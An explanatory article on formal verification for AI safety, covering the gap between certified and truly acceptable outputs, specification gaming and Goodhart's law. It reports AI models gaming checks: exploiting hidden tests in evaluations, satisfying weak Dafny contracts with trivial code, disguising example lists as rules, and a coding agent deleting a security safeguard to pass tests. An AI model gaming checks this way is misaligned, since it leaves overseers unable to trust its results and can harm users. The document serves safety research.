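# Optimization within verified bounds and the gaming of incomplete safety specifications

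## What does a safety proof cover, and what does it leave to the optimizer?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a written requirement. Engineers use it in passenger aviation, on railways, and for a few security-critical programs such as seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A group of researchers has recently proposed extending it to advanced AI. Under their proposal, an AI system may be complicated and opaque, but a separate procedure must check a proof that each output is safe before that output takes effect, whether it is a plan, a program, or a setting for a machine.

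Operators want the cheapest schedule, the fastest program or the highest yield as well as safety, so they have the AI system search the outputs that pass the safety check for the one that scores best. This is optimization within verified bounds. The proof shows only that an output meets a written requirement in a mathematical model of the world. An output with a valid proof can still do harm if the requirement differs from what people meant or the model differs from what happens.

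### The framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the proposal its usual form, which has three components (Definition 3.1). The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that proves that an output meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

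The definition also sets requirements for each component. The specification should encode society's risk criteria, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must supply a quantitative guarantee, which may be a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that provably converges with more computing time. The world model should include every future effect "relevant to the safety specification" and, where feasible, overstate the range of what could happen.

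In the formal version, the specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a world model and a policy (the rule by which the system acts). The system qualifies if the verifier's value for that number falls in a permitted range. If the number is the probability of meeting the requirement, a range containing only 1 means the system must be certain to meet it. A wider range allows some probability of violation, called a risk budget.

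The framework separates safety from usefulness. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a defence by Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, describes the combination as a "reach-avoid problem": the safety specification marks the states the system must avoid, and a separate performance requirement describes what it should reach. This division makes specifications easier to write, since nobody has to formalize everything people value. But anything the safety specification omits is unprotected when the system is optimized for performance, unless the performance requirement happens to include it.

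### Certified outputs and acceptable outputs

Let S be the certified set: all outputs for which the verifier has produced a guarantee. Let A be the acceptable set: all outputs whose real consequences are in fact acceptable. A chooser receives a task objective U, a score for each output, and picks

x* = the output in S with the highest U(x).

A proof that x* is in S shows that x* is in A only if every certified output is acceptable (S ⊆ A). The verifier does not check this condition, which is a claim about rivers, machines and human judgement. Within S, U alone determines which member the chooser takes.

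Suppose a planner sets the daily output of a chemical works beside a river. In the world model, producing x tonnes a day results in a concentration of 0.1x milligrams per litre (mg/l) of a certain substance in the water. The safety specification requires the concentration to stay at or below 10 mg/l for 30 days. Since 0.1x ≤ 10 exactly when x ≤ 100, the certified set runs from 0 to 100 tonnes a day. The task objective is to maximize tonnage, so the planner chooses 100. Whether that output is acceptable depends on the fish, the weather and the people downstream, which the proof does not take into account.

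It helps to put two more sets between S and A. Let M be the outputs that meet the specification in the world model, and W the outputs that meet it in the actual world. Certified outputs are sure to be acceptable if

S ⊆ M ⊆ W ⊆ A.

Each inclusion can fail independently. S ⊆ M fails if the verifier is faulty, M ⊆ W fails if the world model is wrong, and W ⊆ A fails if the specification permits harm. A variable missing from the model can make either of the last two fail, depending on what the variable does.

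### Three gaps and a bug

Suppose that adult fish tolerate 10 mg/l of substance A but young fish die above 8. Even if the world model is exact and the proof is correct, the young fish die when the river carries the predicted 10 mg/l. The proof certifies outputs above 80 tonnes, although they kill young fish, because the specification permits concentrations up to 10 mg/l. Once somebody knows about the young fish, they can easily fix the specification by changing the 10 to an 8, but most real requirements are harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that "harm" is a vague term with contested borderline cases, and that whether a chatbot's advice does harm may depend on many facts about the world. On their scale of specifications, level 3 consists of hand-written rules for limited, tractable properties, such as the river limit, while level 7 would encode everything that humans might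 want in every context. An engineer who writes a level 3 rule has to hope that whatever it leaves out will not be harmed.

An error in the world model can make the guarantee fail even when the specification is exactly right. Suppose that the river runs low in summer and the true concentration is 0.12x. An output of 100 tonnes a day then produces a concentration of 12 mg/l, and any output above about 83 tonnes breaks a limit that the verifier has proved it will keep. In an essay on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson argues more generally that such guarantees only ever apply to simplified and uncertain representations of the world. Ammann accepts this but answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. If the model gives a range that is sure to contain the true value, and the verifier proves that the specification holds across the whole range, the guarantee also holds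 for the real system. Formal-methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation.

In the river example, a model that puts the concentration between 0.08x and 0.13x would certify only outputs up to about 77 tonnes a day. The true value of 0.12x lies inside that range, so the real river stays within the limit, but the works produces 23 tonnes less a day. Ammann gives a less tidy example from biology: a test of whether any of a virus's proteins could get it into a human cell. Blocking every sequence that fails the test would keep out dangerous viruses, but also some helpful gene therapies.

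How far this can go is in dispute. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who took part in the workshop where the framework was drafted and declined co-authorship, replied under Ammann's post that he found it laughable to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. He worries that models would be so cautious that they certify nothing anyone wants. If the range for the river had to stretch to 1.0x, the works could make 10 tonnes a day. An engineer can narrow that range by measuring the river, but it is much less clear how anyone would narrow the range for the behaviour of individual people. Ammann recommends the approach for domains with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and advises against it for chatbots.

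A guarantee can at least account for any error that remains in the world model. Under a simple rule from Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is a day and the chance of error is 1% per day, the guaranteed probability falls to about 74% over the 30 days at the chemical works. This guarantee depends on ε being valid for the outputs that the optimizer actually picks.

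The remaining gap concerns variables that the world model omits. Suppose each tonne of product also releases a substance B that the model has no variable for, and producing 100 tonnes a day releases enough B to make the water downstream undrinkable. The equation for substance A is correct and the limit on A is sensible. But people write the specification in terms of the model's variables, so rewording it won't help until somebody extends the model. The criterion that the model must include all relevant effects doesn't close the gap either, because "relevant" means relevant to the specification, and a specification about A gives nobody a reason to model B. If B reacted in the water to form more A, the criterion would require the model to include B, and leaving it out would show up as an error in the predicted concentration of A.

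The Perseverance Mars lander is a real example, given by Dickson and quoted by Ammann. Its guarantee covered the internal logic of the onboard software, but not the physical landing, or a short circuit or defective transistor in the computer that ran the software. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the underlying hardware. They propose extending verification to sensors, memory and processors, which would bring more of the physics into the model.

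A bug in the proof checker, by contrast, can produce a certificate that is false even within the verifier's own world model. For example, the verifier might certify 120 tonnes a day even though that output reaches 12 mg/l in the model. A second checker can expose this error without any measurements from the river. Engineers also have this kind of failure under better control than the others. A program that finds proofs may be enormous, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check them, so people need to understand only those lines. A flawless checker secures S ⊆ M but does not strengthen the rest of the chain.

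Ammann's post includes a proposal to take most of the choice away from the optimizer. The verifier would demand a proof that the output is correct and that no other output is. The AI system could then only give the answer or decline, which conveys one bit of information. This is meant to stop a hostile system from hiding messages or other effects in its choice among several valid answers. For the planner, the whole-number outputs from 0 to 100 tonnes offer 101 options, enough to encode almost 7 bits. If the planner were instead asked for the highest certified output, the only valid answer would be 100 tonnes, and it couldn't hide a message by choosing among answers. But an output of 100 tonnes also kills the young fish. Requiring a unique answer doesn't fix gaps in the specification, because the one correct answer may itself lie outside A.

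### Specification gaming and Goodhart's law

Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a formal requirement in a way its writers did not intend. It requires neither malice nor any understanding of what they wanted. A search algorithm that tries every output and keeps the best-scoring one will do it whenever that output meets the requirement but not the intent behind it. Dalrymple and colleagues treat the difference between what people specify and what they intend as one of the basic problems of AI safety, hard to avoid in any open-ended domain and already visible in existing systems.

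Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, explains why gaps that seem harmless at first can become serious. It is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose the regulator chose substance A because, over decades of ordinary operation, rivers with little A in them had been healthy. That correlation held for the production methods people used. If the planner can now choose the method as well as the tonnage, it may find a process that releases hardly any A but a lot of B, and that lets the works produce far more under the same limit. Measurements of A would still be accurate, but a low reading would no longer indicate a healthy river.

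Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal is exposed to this problem. A stand-in for harm may match people's judgements well in normal situations but stop matching them once a system optimizes against it. They therefore warn that a safety specification "may need to be highly accurate", especially for systems that are strong at optimization or planning. They do not say how accurate, or how the required accuracy grows with the strength of the system. They add that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do, and Ammann argues that an advantage of theirs is that it is explicit, so outsiders can inspect it and object. This helps with gaps that someone can spot by reading, but an inspector who has never heard of substance B will approve the river limit, as the regulator did.

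Strong current systems look for gaps in stated requirements. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model's cheating included packing exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. METR estimated the model's time horizon (the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time) at about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. METR considers neither figure robust.

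Later tests had similar results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined attempted to cheat in cybersecurity tasks. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the rate over 475 runs was 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. On the Center for AI Safety's newer CheatBench, the probability of cheating ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for xAI's Grok, according to IT Brew's October 2026 article *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

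AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and thinks training methods matter a good deal. It expects more capable models to cheat in ways that are harder to detect, however. The requirements in these evaluations were test suites, hidden answers and written rules. A formal proof is a stricter requirement, and the percentages do not apply to it.

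## Have formal specifications been satisfied in unintended ways?

Formal specifications have been satisfied in unintended ways in at least two fields. In program verification, a language model learned to write programs that pass a proof checker without doing what they were meant to do. In mathematics, AI systems have proved theorems that turned out to differ from the ones mathematicians had in mind. The proof checkers made no mistakes in these cases, but the specifications people gave them did not match what those people intended.

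### Training a model against a proof checker

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer writes a method with a contract, in which `requires` lines state what must be true of the method's inputs and `ensures` lines state what must be true of its result. The verifier tries to prove that the code meets the contract for every permitted input. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT master's thesis, Tan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, using the verifier's verdicts as the reward.

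Tan trained the model on 618 tasks and held back another 265 for testing. Each task consisted of an English description, a Dafny contract, and a method with an empty body for the model to fill in. The model made eight attempts at each training task, and training made the better-scoring attempts more likely. An attempt earned 1 if it compiled and verified, 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification, and 0 otherwise. Tan also anticipated some cheating, so an attempt scored 0 if it altered the contract or used an escape hatch such as `assume false`, which lets the verifier prove anything by making it assume a falsehood.

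The mean reward on the held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 after 430 training steps, then fell to 0.539 by the end of training. A program that compiles but fails verification still earns 0.1, so the mean reward can exceed the pass rate. At the best checkpoint, between 53% and 58% of the programs must have verified, depending on how many of the failures compiled. The initial 0.022 could have come entirely from programs that compiled but failed verification.

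Tan then read some of the programs. For a task named "Cowbell Packing", the contract placed a single requirement on the result. Here it is, with the model's solution between the braces:

```
ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The contract requires only that the result is not negative, so returning 0 satisfies it. The proof is valid for every input, the contract is unchanged, and the code uses no escape hatch. In the terms of the previous section, the program is in the certified set S but outside the acceptable set A. A better verifier would also certify it, because it meets the specification in the actual world.

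In another task, the contract gave away the answer. It defined a helper function, `RemainingFarmArea`, which works out the area as ab − a − b + 1 from the farm's dimensions a and b. It then required the result to equal the helper's value:

```
ensures result == RemainingFarmArea(a, b)
{
  result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);
}
```

For the farm problem, the model called the helper function that the contract used to define the right answer. Tan classes both programs as specification hacking, but the farm program gives users the correct remaining area, while the cowbell-packing program always returns 0. The farm program fails only as a training exercise, because the model earned full reward without working out an algorithm.

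It is unclear how much of the 0.581 came from loopholes like these. Tan inspected only the five held-out tasks whose outputs the training run had logged, and calls the analysis diagnostic rather than exhaustive. On those five, the model's programs quickly became short and repetitive.

Tan's next step gives indirect evidence of how common bad contracts were. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2,334 Dafny tasks from a larger benchmark on how well the contract matched the English description, how much it gave away, and how difficult the task was. Only 1,149 passed the filter. Of the 677 tasks from APPS, the collection of programming problems behind the first experiment, 196 passed, the lowest share of any source. But the filter also removed tasks for being too easy, so the discarded half were not all defective, and the scores are only a language model's estimates.

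Tan then trained the same 7B model on the filtered tasks, followed by a 30B model that received the verifier's error messages and could try again.

| Training run | Measure on held-out tasks | Before | Best | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, original tasks | Staged reward, one attempt | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| 7B model, filtered tasks | Staged reward, one attempt | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |
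| 30B model, filtered tasks | Share verified within four attempts | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

In a like-for-like comparison, the 30B model improved from 5.4% to 31.1%. The thesis's abstract reports an improvement in the verified pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%, but those two numbers measure different things, on models of different sizes, with different numbers of attempts. The much lower reward in the second row does not prove that the first model had mostly been exploiting weak contracts, because the filtered tasks are also harder.

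Comparing two training runs that differ only in the verifier can test whether a weak verifier causes this behaviour. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, using a different kind of task. A model reads descriptions of trains, including which ones travel east, and has to find a logical rule that explains why, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A program checks only whether the rule labels every listed train correctly, so an answer that just lists the eastbound trains by name also passes.

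A stricter check catches such lists. It renames all the trains and cars, keeps their colours and other properties the same, and tests the same answer again. A list then fails because it refers to trains that no longer exist, while a real rule still works. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one base model, one against each check. Under the original check, a gap between passing and finding the rule opened midway through training and kept growing. Under the stricter check, it stayed near zero.

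Finished commercial models take the same shortcut. GPT-5-mini produced no lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Together, the models tested produced 40 shortcuts on the benchmark's ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. Models not trained with this kind of reinforcement learning, such as GPT-4o, produced none. They differ from the GPT-5 family in many other ways, so the training comparison is better evidence of cause, though it covers only one benchmark.

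### Which verifier errors does training exploit?

Some verifier errors do much more damage than others. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a setting small enough for a computer to calculate every answer's true score. It used authorization policies, rules that allow or block an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool the agent wants to use and its earlier violations. The model had to explain decisions by citing the features responsible. There are 124,416 possible combinations of features, so a program can enumerate them and determine exactly which features settled any decision.

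The researchers built seven degraded versions of the exact checker and trained a model with about 4 billion parameters against them for 150 steps per run. The exact checker also scored every answer, but its scores did not affect the training.

One degraded checker rewarded explanations that cited a sufficient set of features, meaning a set whose values settle the decision whatever the other features are. Adding irrelevant features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so the checker could not penalize padding, and the model learned to pad its explanations. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when three were enough to settle the decision. On 96 held-out cases, the degraded checker gave the trained model a score of 0.940, but the model's true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training against the exact checker instead raised the true score to 0.871, averaged over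 two runs.

A checker that scored only whether the model had correctly written "allow" or "block" failed differently. Almost every answer earned full marks immediately, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. Random errors in reading the explanations weakened the training signal. Using a checker that could not distinguish features within the same group did little harm, and neither did using a language model as the judge.

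The damaging checkers overrated something that the model could easily produce more of. Arunkumar and colleagues could partly predict the damage before training by measuring how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to score too high. The sufficiency checker preferred the worse one about 21% of the time. It did damage in all ten replication runs, relative to training with the exact checker, and in seven the damage exceeded two standard errors. But the amount of damage did not replicate, so these measurements can flag a dangerous checker but can't predict how much harm it will do. These results come from small models and one training recipe.

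### Correct proofs of the wrong theorem

Lean is a proof assistant. A mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The theorem's statement serves the same role as a safety specification in other settings. Much of the experience with AI and Lean comes from the more than a thousand problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, catalogues them on a website.

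In November 2025, Harmonic's theorem-proving system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for Erdős problem 124, which had been open for almost 30 years. Boris Alexeev, who ran the system, described the theorem as "a faithful formalization of (a strengthening of) the conjecture" stated on Bloom's site. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis which made the problem a consequence of a known result". Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes both.

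Bloom gave his account in a Lean discussion thread, Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025). Erdős had posed two versions of the problem, a harder one in a 1996 paper with three co-authors and an easier one in two problem collections of 1997. Aristotle proved the easier one, and its proof appears to have no bearing on the harder one. Bloom thought it possible that Erdős had meant the harder version and miswrote it, though he called this pure speculation. His account is compatible with Alexeev's because Alexeev compared the Lean theorem with the website, while Bloom compared the website with the 1996 paper.

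The Lean statement had a separate flaw. It came from a public library of formalized problems maintained by Google DeepMind, and according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper that describes the library, the statement initially contained an unintended extra hypothesis. A proof that relied on this hypothesis would have settled less than the problem on the website required, but Aristotle's proof happened not to need it.

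A larger study shows how often mathematically correct answers can fail to address the intended question. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, on the 700 Erdős problems that were still open in December 2025. Aletheia checked its own answers in ordinary language, without Lean, and put forward 212 as potentially correct. Human mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them, judging 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question as Erdős meant it, and nine of those 13 problems already had a solution in the literature.

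Feng and colleagues call the other 50 correct solutions "mathematically vacuous". Many arose because Aletheia had not been given the necessary definitions. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but the researchers left them out of the prompt, so the agent confused, for instance, two operations that are both called convolution. Other misreadings came from errors on the website or in Erdős's own writing. For problem 75, the site had copied the question accurately from one of his papers, but the question in the paper was wrong.

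A requirement to prove everything in Lean would have helped weed out the 137 flawed answers, but not the 50 that were valid arguments about something else. Joseph Myers made essentially this point in Asher's *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (2026), a Lean thread about the study. In the same thread, Kevin Barreto, who co-wrote the study, said he had pushed for automatic formalization but the team rejected it because checking the formal statements would take too much effort.

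A solver can produce results like these without any bias toward flawed statements. Suppose that 35 of 700 open problems have a mistake in the wording that makes them easy. A solver that succeeds on 80% of the flawed problems and 1% of the others will solve 28 flawed problems and about 7 sound ones. Flawed problems then account for 80% of its successes, although they are only 5% of the set. If its success rate on sound problems rises to 10%, that share falls to about 30%.

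The library's maintainers use this effect to find errors. They regularly run provers such as AlphaProof over the whole collection to look for proofs and disproofs, and report that the results mainly reveal misformalizations, which are formal statements that fail to capture the intended mathematics. They have fixed 291 so far in a collection that now holds 7,559 statements. The two most common types, at 48% and 35% of the total, are translation errors, where the original text was clear but the Lean version departed from it. A careful reader can find these by comparing the two versions. The mistake in Problem 124 is harder to find because it was in the original text, and such mistakes may be undercounted for the same reason.

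Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran another DeepMind agent on all 353 Erdős statements then in the library. It resolved nine, at a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, found that these nine results belong to seven problems, of which four were unambiguously resolved. Problem 741 uses the term "density", which has several definitions. The agent disproved the claim under one and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third. The agent also settled two of the three parts of problem 12, and only a variant of problem 138 that Erdős had also posed.

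Adamczewski and Bloom report that none of the nine involved a misformalization, although it would be wrong to count them as nine solved Erdős problems. The same system also resolved 44 conjectures about integer sequences. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that a human reviewed all 44 and found no misformalizations, but it says the full collection probably contains some.

When people notice a misreading, they can correct the question and try again. Erdős Problem 728 was stated vaguely on Bloom's site, and a first AI proof settled one reading of it, but nobody knew whether Erdős had meant that reading. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that another run of Aristotle in January 2026 produced the proof that mathematicians now accept as a full resolution.

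### What can checks on the specification catch?

Long before language models existed, hardware engineers encountered designs that satisfied specifications for the wrong reason. In model checking, a program explores every state a chip design can reach and tests whether a property holds throughout. A typical property is "whenever a request arrives, a grant follows". If a mistake in the model prevents any request from arriving, the property is true and the tool reports a pass, even if the circuit that issues grants is broken. Engineers call this a vacuous pass. In 1997, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM described a way to detect it automatically.

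For a property of the form "whenever p, then q", the tool also tests "whenever p, then false". This second property can hold only if p never occurs. If both pass, the first result was vacuous. If the second fails, the tool produces a run in which p does occur, and the engineer can watch q follow. In the river example, a rule that the concentration must stay below 10 mg/l whenever a certain valve is open would pass vacuously in a model where the valve is always shut. (A controller can also bring about a vacuous pass itself, by acting so that one of its own assumptions becomes false.)

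This test would not have flagged the cowbell contract. If `result >= 0` is replaced with `false`, no program can meet the requirement for a valid input, so the original requirement does have an effect, but it is too weak. A more useful test for weak requirements is to check whether a program known to be wrong, such as one that always returns 0, verifies. The Formal Conjectures library checks its mathematical definitions in a similar way. More than a third of its statements are tests and basic facts about the definitions, and if a prover disproves an easy case known to be true, a definition must be wrong.

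Other tools protect the specification from the system that has to satisfy it. For their benchmark of 68 open Erdős conjectures, Adamczewski, of the research organization Epoch AI, and Bloom accept a proof only if it passes Comparator, a checker from the organization that develops Lean. Comparator holds a trusted copy of the theorem and assumes that the submitter may be trying to cheat. It blocks

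- proofs of a theorem that merely resembles the trusted one;
- changes to a definition that would make the theorem trivial;
- extra axioms, and the `sorry` placeholder with which Lean users mark a missing proof;
- tricks that switch off or get around the kernel, which it defeats by checking the whole proof again from scratch;
- code that tries to alter the verdict while the submission compiles, which it runs in an isolated sandbox.

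None of this can reveal a wrong statement. Comparator checks a proof only against the trusted copy of the statement, so if that copy omits a hypothesis, a genuine proof of it passes every test. If Comparator had checked Aristotle's proof of problem 124 against the statement on the website, the proof would have passed.

Epoch's benchmark therefore depends on Bloom. He chose among the available versions of the 50 statements from the DeepMind library and reviewed each of the 18 that an automatic pipeline had formalized. Where a problem was vague, he picked the question that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest one. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures in the main test and three more in further attempts with varying budgets. Bloom's summaries of the five describe real mathematics, including a counterexample to a conjecture that Erdős first posed in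 1931. With carefully chosen statements, a strong system produced results that did not rely on loopholes. But a leading expert on the problems had to read the statements one at a time, and mathematical statements are usually much easier to define precisely than harm.

Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, try to find bad specifications before an AI agent starts work. They deal with coding tasks in which the written description and the tests contradict each other, so that no honest program can satisfy both. One AI agent reads the description and the codebase, without seeing the tests, and writes a Lean specification of the intended behaviour. A second translates the tests into Lean. If the two can be connected, Lean checks a proof that

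there is no program f such that f meets the specification and f passes the tests.

SpecGuard was tested on tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software tasks, after their tests had been altered to conflict with the task descriptions. It detected up to 72.8% of the conflicts, using Claude Fable 5, and produced a Lean certificate for up to 51.1%, using GPT-5.6 Sol. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it wrongly cleared 8.1% of the altered tasks, compared with 39.8% when the same model judged them without SpecGuard. Part of that difference arises because SpecGuard can abstain, which it did in 34.9% of cases. It also raised false alarms on 6.0% of unaltered tasks, compared with 2.3% for the model alone. Of 22 real conflicts from recent GitHub projects, SpecGuard identified nine and certified eight.

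A certificate proves that the two Lean translations conflict, but Biyani and Dvijotham acknowledge that it does not prove the translations accurately represent the description and the tests. They audited 60 certificates by hand and found 52 faithful. The problem SpecGuard is meant to solve therefore recurs on a smaller scale, in roughly one certificate out of eight.

SpecGuard also looks only for contradictions, and the cowbell contract is consistent with the description. A program that packs the cowbells properly returns a non-negative number, so it satisfies both. A system can satisfy a contract that is too weak without doing the work, and searching for contradictions will not find such contracts.

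### Did anyone look for the loopholes, and did they do harm?

Aristotle proved the statement it was given, and nothing in the accounts of problem 124 suggests that it knew of the harder version, let alone chose to avoid it. Aletheia misread questions partly because people had not told it the conventions. Both systems did what a competent mathematician might have done with the same text.

Tan's model is a more suspicious case, but it also gives no evidence of planning. Training favoured outputs that scored well, and `result := 0` earned full reward regardless of how much the model understood of the task.

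Some of the answers that Helff and colleagues collected look more like deliberate deception. GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list of examples in the form of a general rule, saying in effect that a train is eastbound if it has this particular car, or that one, or the next. The researchers find this form particularly concerning and suggest that optimization may favour hiding the shortcut. However, a model might also write this if it had failed to find a pattern but knew that the answer had to be a rule, and the output alone does not show which happened. The exploits that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol's submissions are better evidence of an active search for weaknesses, but they attacked tests and involved no proof.

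None of these works reports real-world harm from an output with a valid proof. Biyani and Dvijotham mention a deployed coding agent that deleted a production database during a code freeze, and Tan mentions an Amazon agent that caused a 13-hour outage, but neither account involves a formal proof. Where there were proofs, the consequences were wasted training and the time mathematicians spent working out what the correct proofs had proved. Feng and colleagues also complain of misleading hype around AI solutions to Erdős problems. The closest the experiments came to a dangerous result is an example in the SpecGuard paper, where a coding agent faced a test that contradicted its instructions. To pass the test, it deleted a line that gives users a new session identifier, which the instructions had explicitly requested as a defence against account takeovers. The agent then correctly reported that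 all tests passed.

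## Why would an optimizer pick a harmful option that the specification permits?

An optimizer picks a harmful option if the specification permits it and it scores higher than the harmless ones. Most things people value take some money, time, energy or space, and an optimizer can often raise its score by taking those resources away from things the specification leaves out, even when those things have no obvious connection to the score.

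### Trading away what the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this idea into a theorem. They describe the state of the world, s, by L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. Each attribute has a minimum value, and people's true utility V increases with every attribute. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents limited resources. C also increases with every attribute, so having more of any attribute uses up resources. A designer gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing it towards the highest value it can reach.

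Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The best possible state sets each attribute to 5, for a total of 20. If the designers specify only revenue and engagement, the optimizer raises both to about 7.1 and reduces diversity and well-being to zero, so the total is about 14.1. When the system starts with high diversity and well-being, true utility rises at first, then levels off and falls.

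The first theorem shows that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy doesn't mention is at its minimum in that state. To see why, suppose that one of them is still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy does mention. This would raise the proxy, so the state was not final.

This may do little harm if the minimum is tolerable. The second theorem gives a condition for serious harm. For every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and have true utility of at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a result that is either impossible or bad. Under this condition, optimizing the proxy eventually brings true utility to or below any level you name, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far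 enough.

The proof uses the same exchange. Compactness guarantees that, within the set of states with true utility of at least u, one state has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can lower an unmentioned attribute, raise a mentioned one and get a higher score. The highest scores therefore lie outside the set, and a robot that keeps improving its score has to leave it. Compactness is also necessary, because without it some proxy allows the robot to reach the highest score while true utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

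In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. Suppose that happiness x and beauty y share resources so that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither can fall below 0, and true utility is x + y. Maximizing happiness alone leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a utility of about 4.25. That is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but a small gain if it started at (2, 2), with a utility of 4. The condition is met in both cases, so it is too weak to establish that optimization leaves people worse off than before. It is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although optimizing a proxy can clearly do damage under those functions too.

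Neth proposes a simpler condition, which is that some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today and every possible world in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's world. If the condition holds, then by the first theorem, optimizing the proxy will eventually make things worse than they are now. The condition seems to fit drinking water or public health. However, these results all concern the long run and don't predict how soon the damage starts.

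### From objectives to safety limits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved their theorems for objectives, and extending them to safety specifications is an inference. Suppose a verifier proves that certain listed attributes stay above set levels, and a certified plan keeps some other attribute, which neither the task objective nor the specification mentions, above its minimum. An optimizer can lower that attribute a little and spend the freed resources on the task. The new plan scores higher, and it also has a valid proof because the listed attributes have not changed. The best certified plan therefore sacrifices unlisted attributes, just as the robot did, and the specification protects the listed ones only down to their set levels.

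Suppose the chemical works can switch to a new process that releases half as much of substance A per tonne. An output of x tonnes a day now results in 0.05x mg/l of A, so the limit of 10 mg/l allows 200 tonnes a day instead of 100. The new process also releases substance B, which makes the river undrinkable but is missing from the world model. Filters would remove B, but the electricity they use would reduce output from 200 tonnes a day to 180. In the planner's model, the filters do nothing except use electricity, so the planner switches them off. The proof is still valid because the concentration of A is 0.05 × 200 = 10 mg/l, which is within the limit.

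People lost their drinking water for an extra 20 tonnes, and the planner would have made the same choice for one extra tonne. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in the worst case, a robot destroys a large amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. It is best to switch such a robot off immediately.

The inference fails when the harmful option gives the optimizer no advantage. If the works has electricity to spare, running the filters doesn't reduce output, so the planner has no reason to switch them off. It has no reason to switch them on either, so the safety of the drinking water depends on how the planner breaks ties. Some attributes that the specification omits even help with the task, since a works with healthy employees probably produces more.

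The argument also fails when the specification is complete for its domain. For example, a contract for a sorting program can require the output to be in order and to contain exactly the same items as the input, which covers nearly everything anyone could want from the result apart from speed and memory use. Few specifications about rivers are nearly that complete.

A specification could instead require everything it doesn't mention to stay the same. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, if the robot holds the unmentioned attributes constant, a suitably built proxy goes up only when true utility does. They concede that this is hard to require when the set of unmentioned attributes is large and unknown. A verifier also can't prove that B stays constant while the world model omits B.

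They also suggest letting people revise the proxy as the robot works, so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute, and people use proxies because they can't measure them all.

### The four forms of Goodhart's law

A measure can stop tracking what people want for reasons other than resource trade-offs. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, gives examples.

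Regressional Goodhart happens when the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get players who are better than average, but not as good as their height suggests. Allowing for the noise in the measure corrects the coach's expectations but doesn't necessarily produce a better team.

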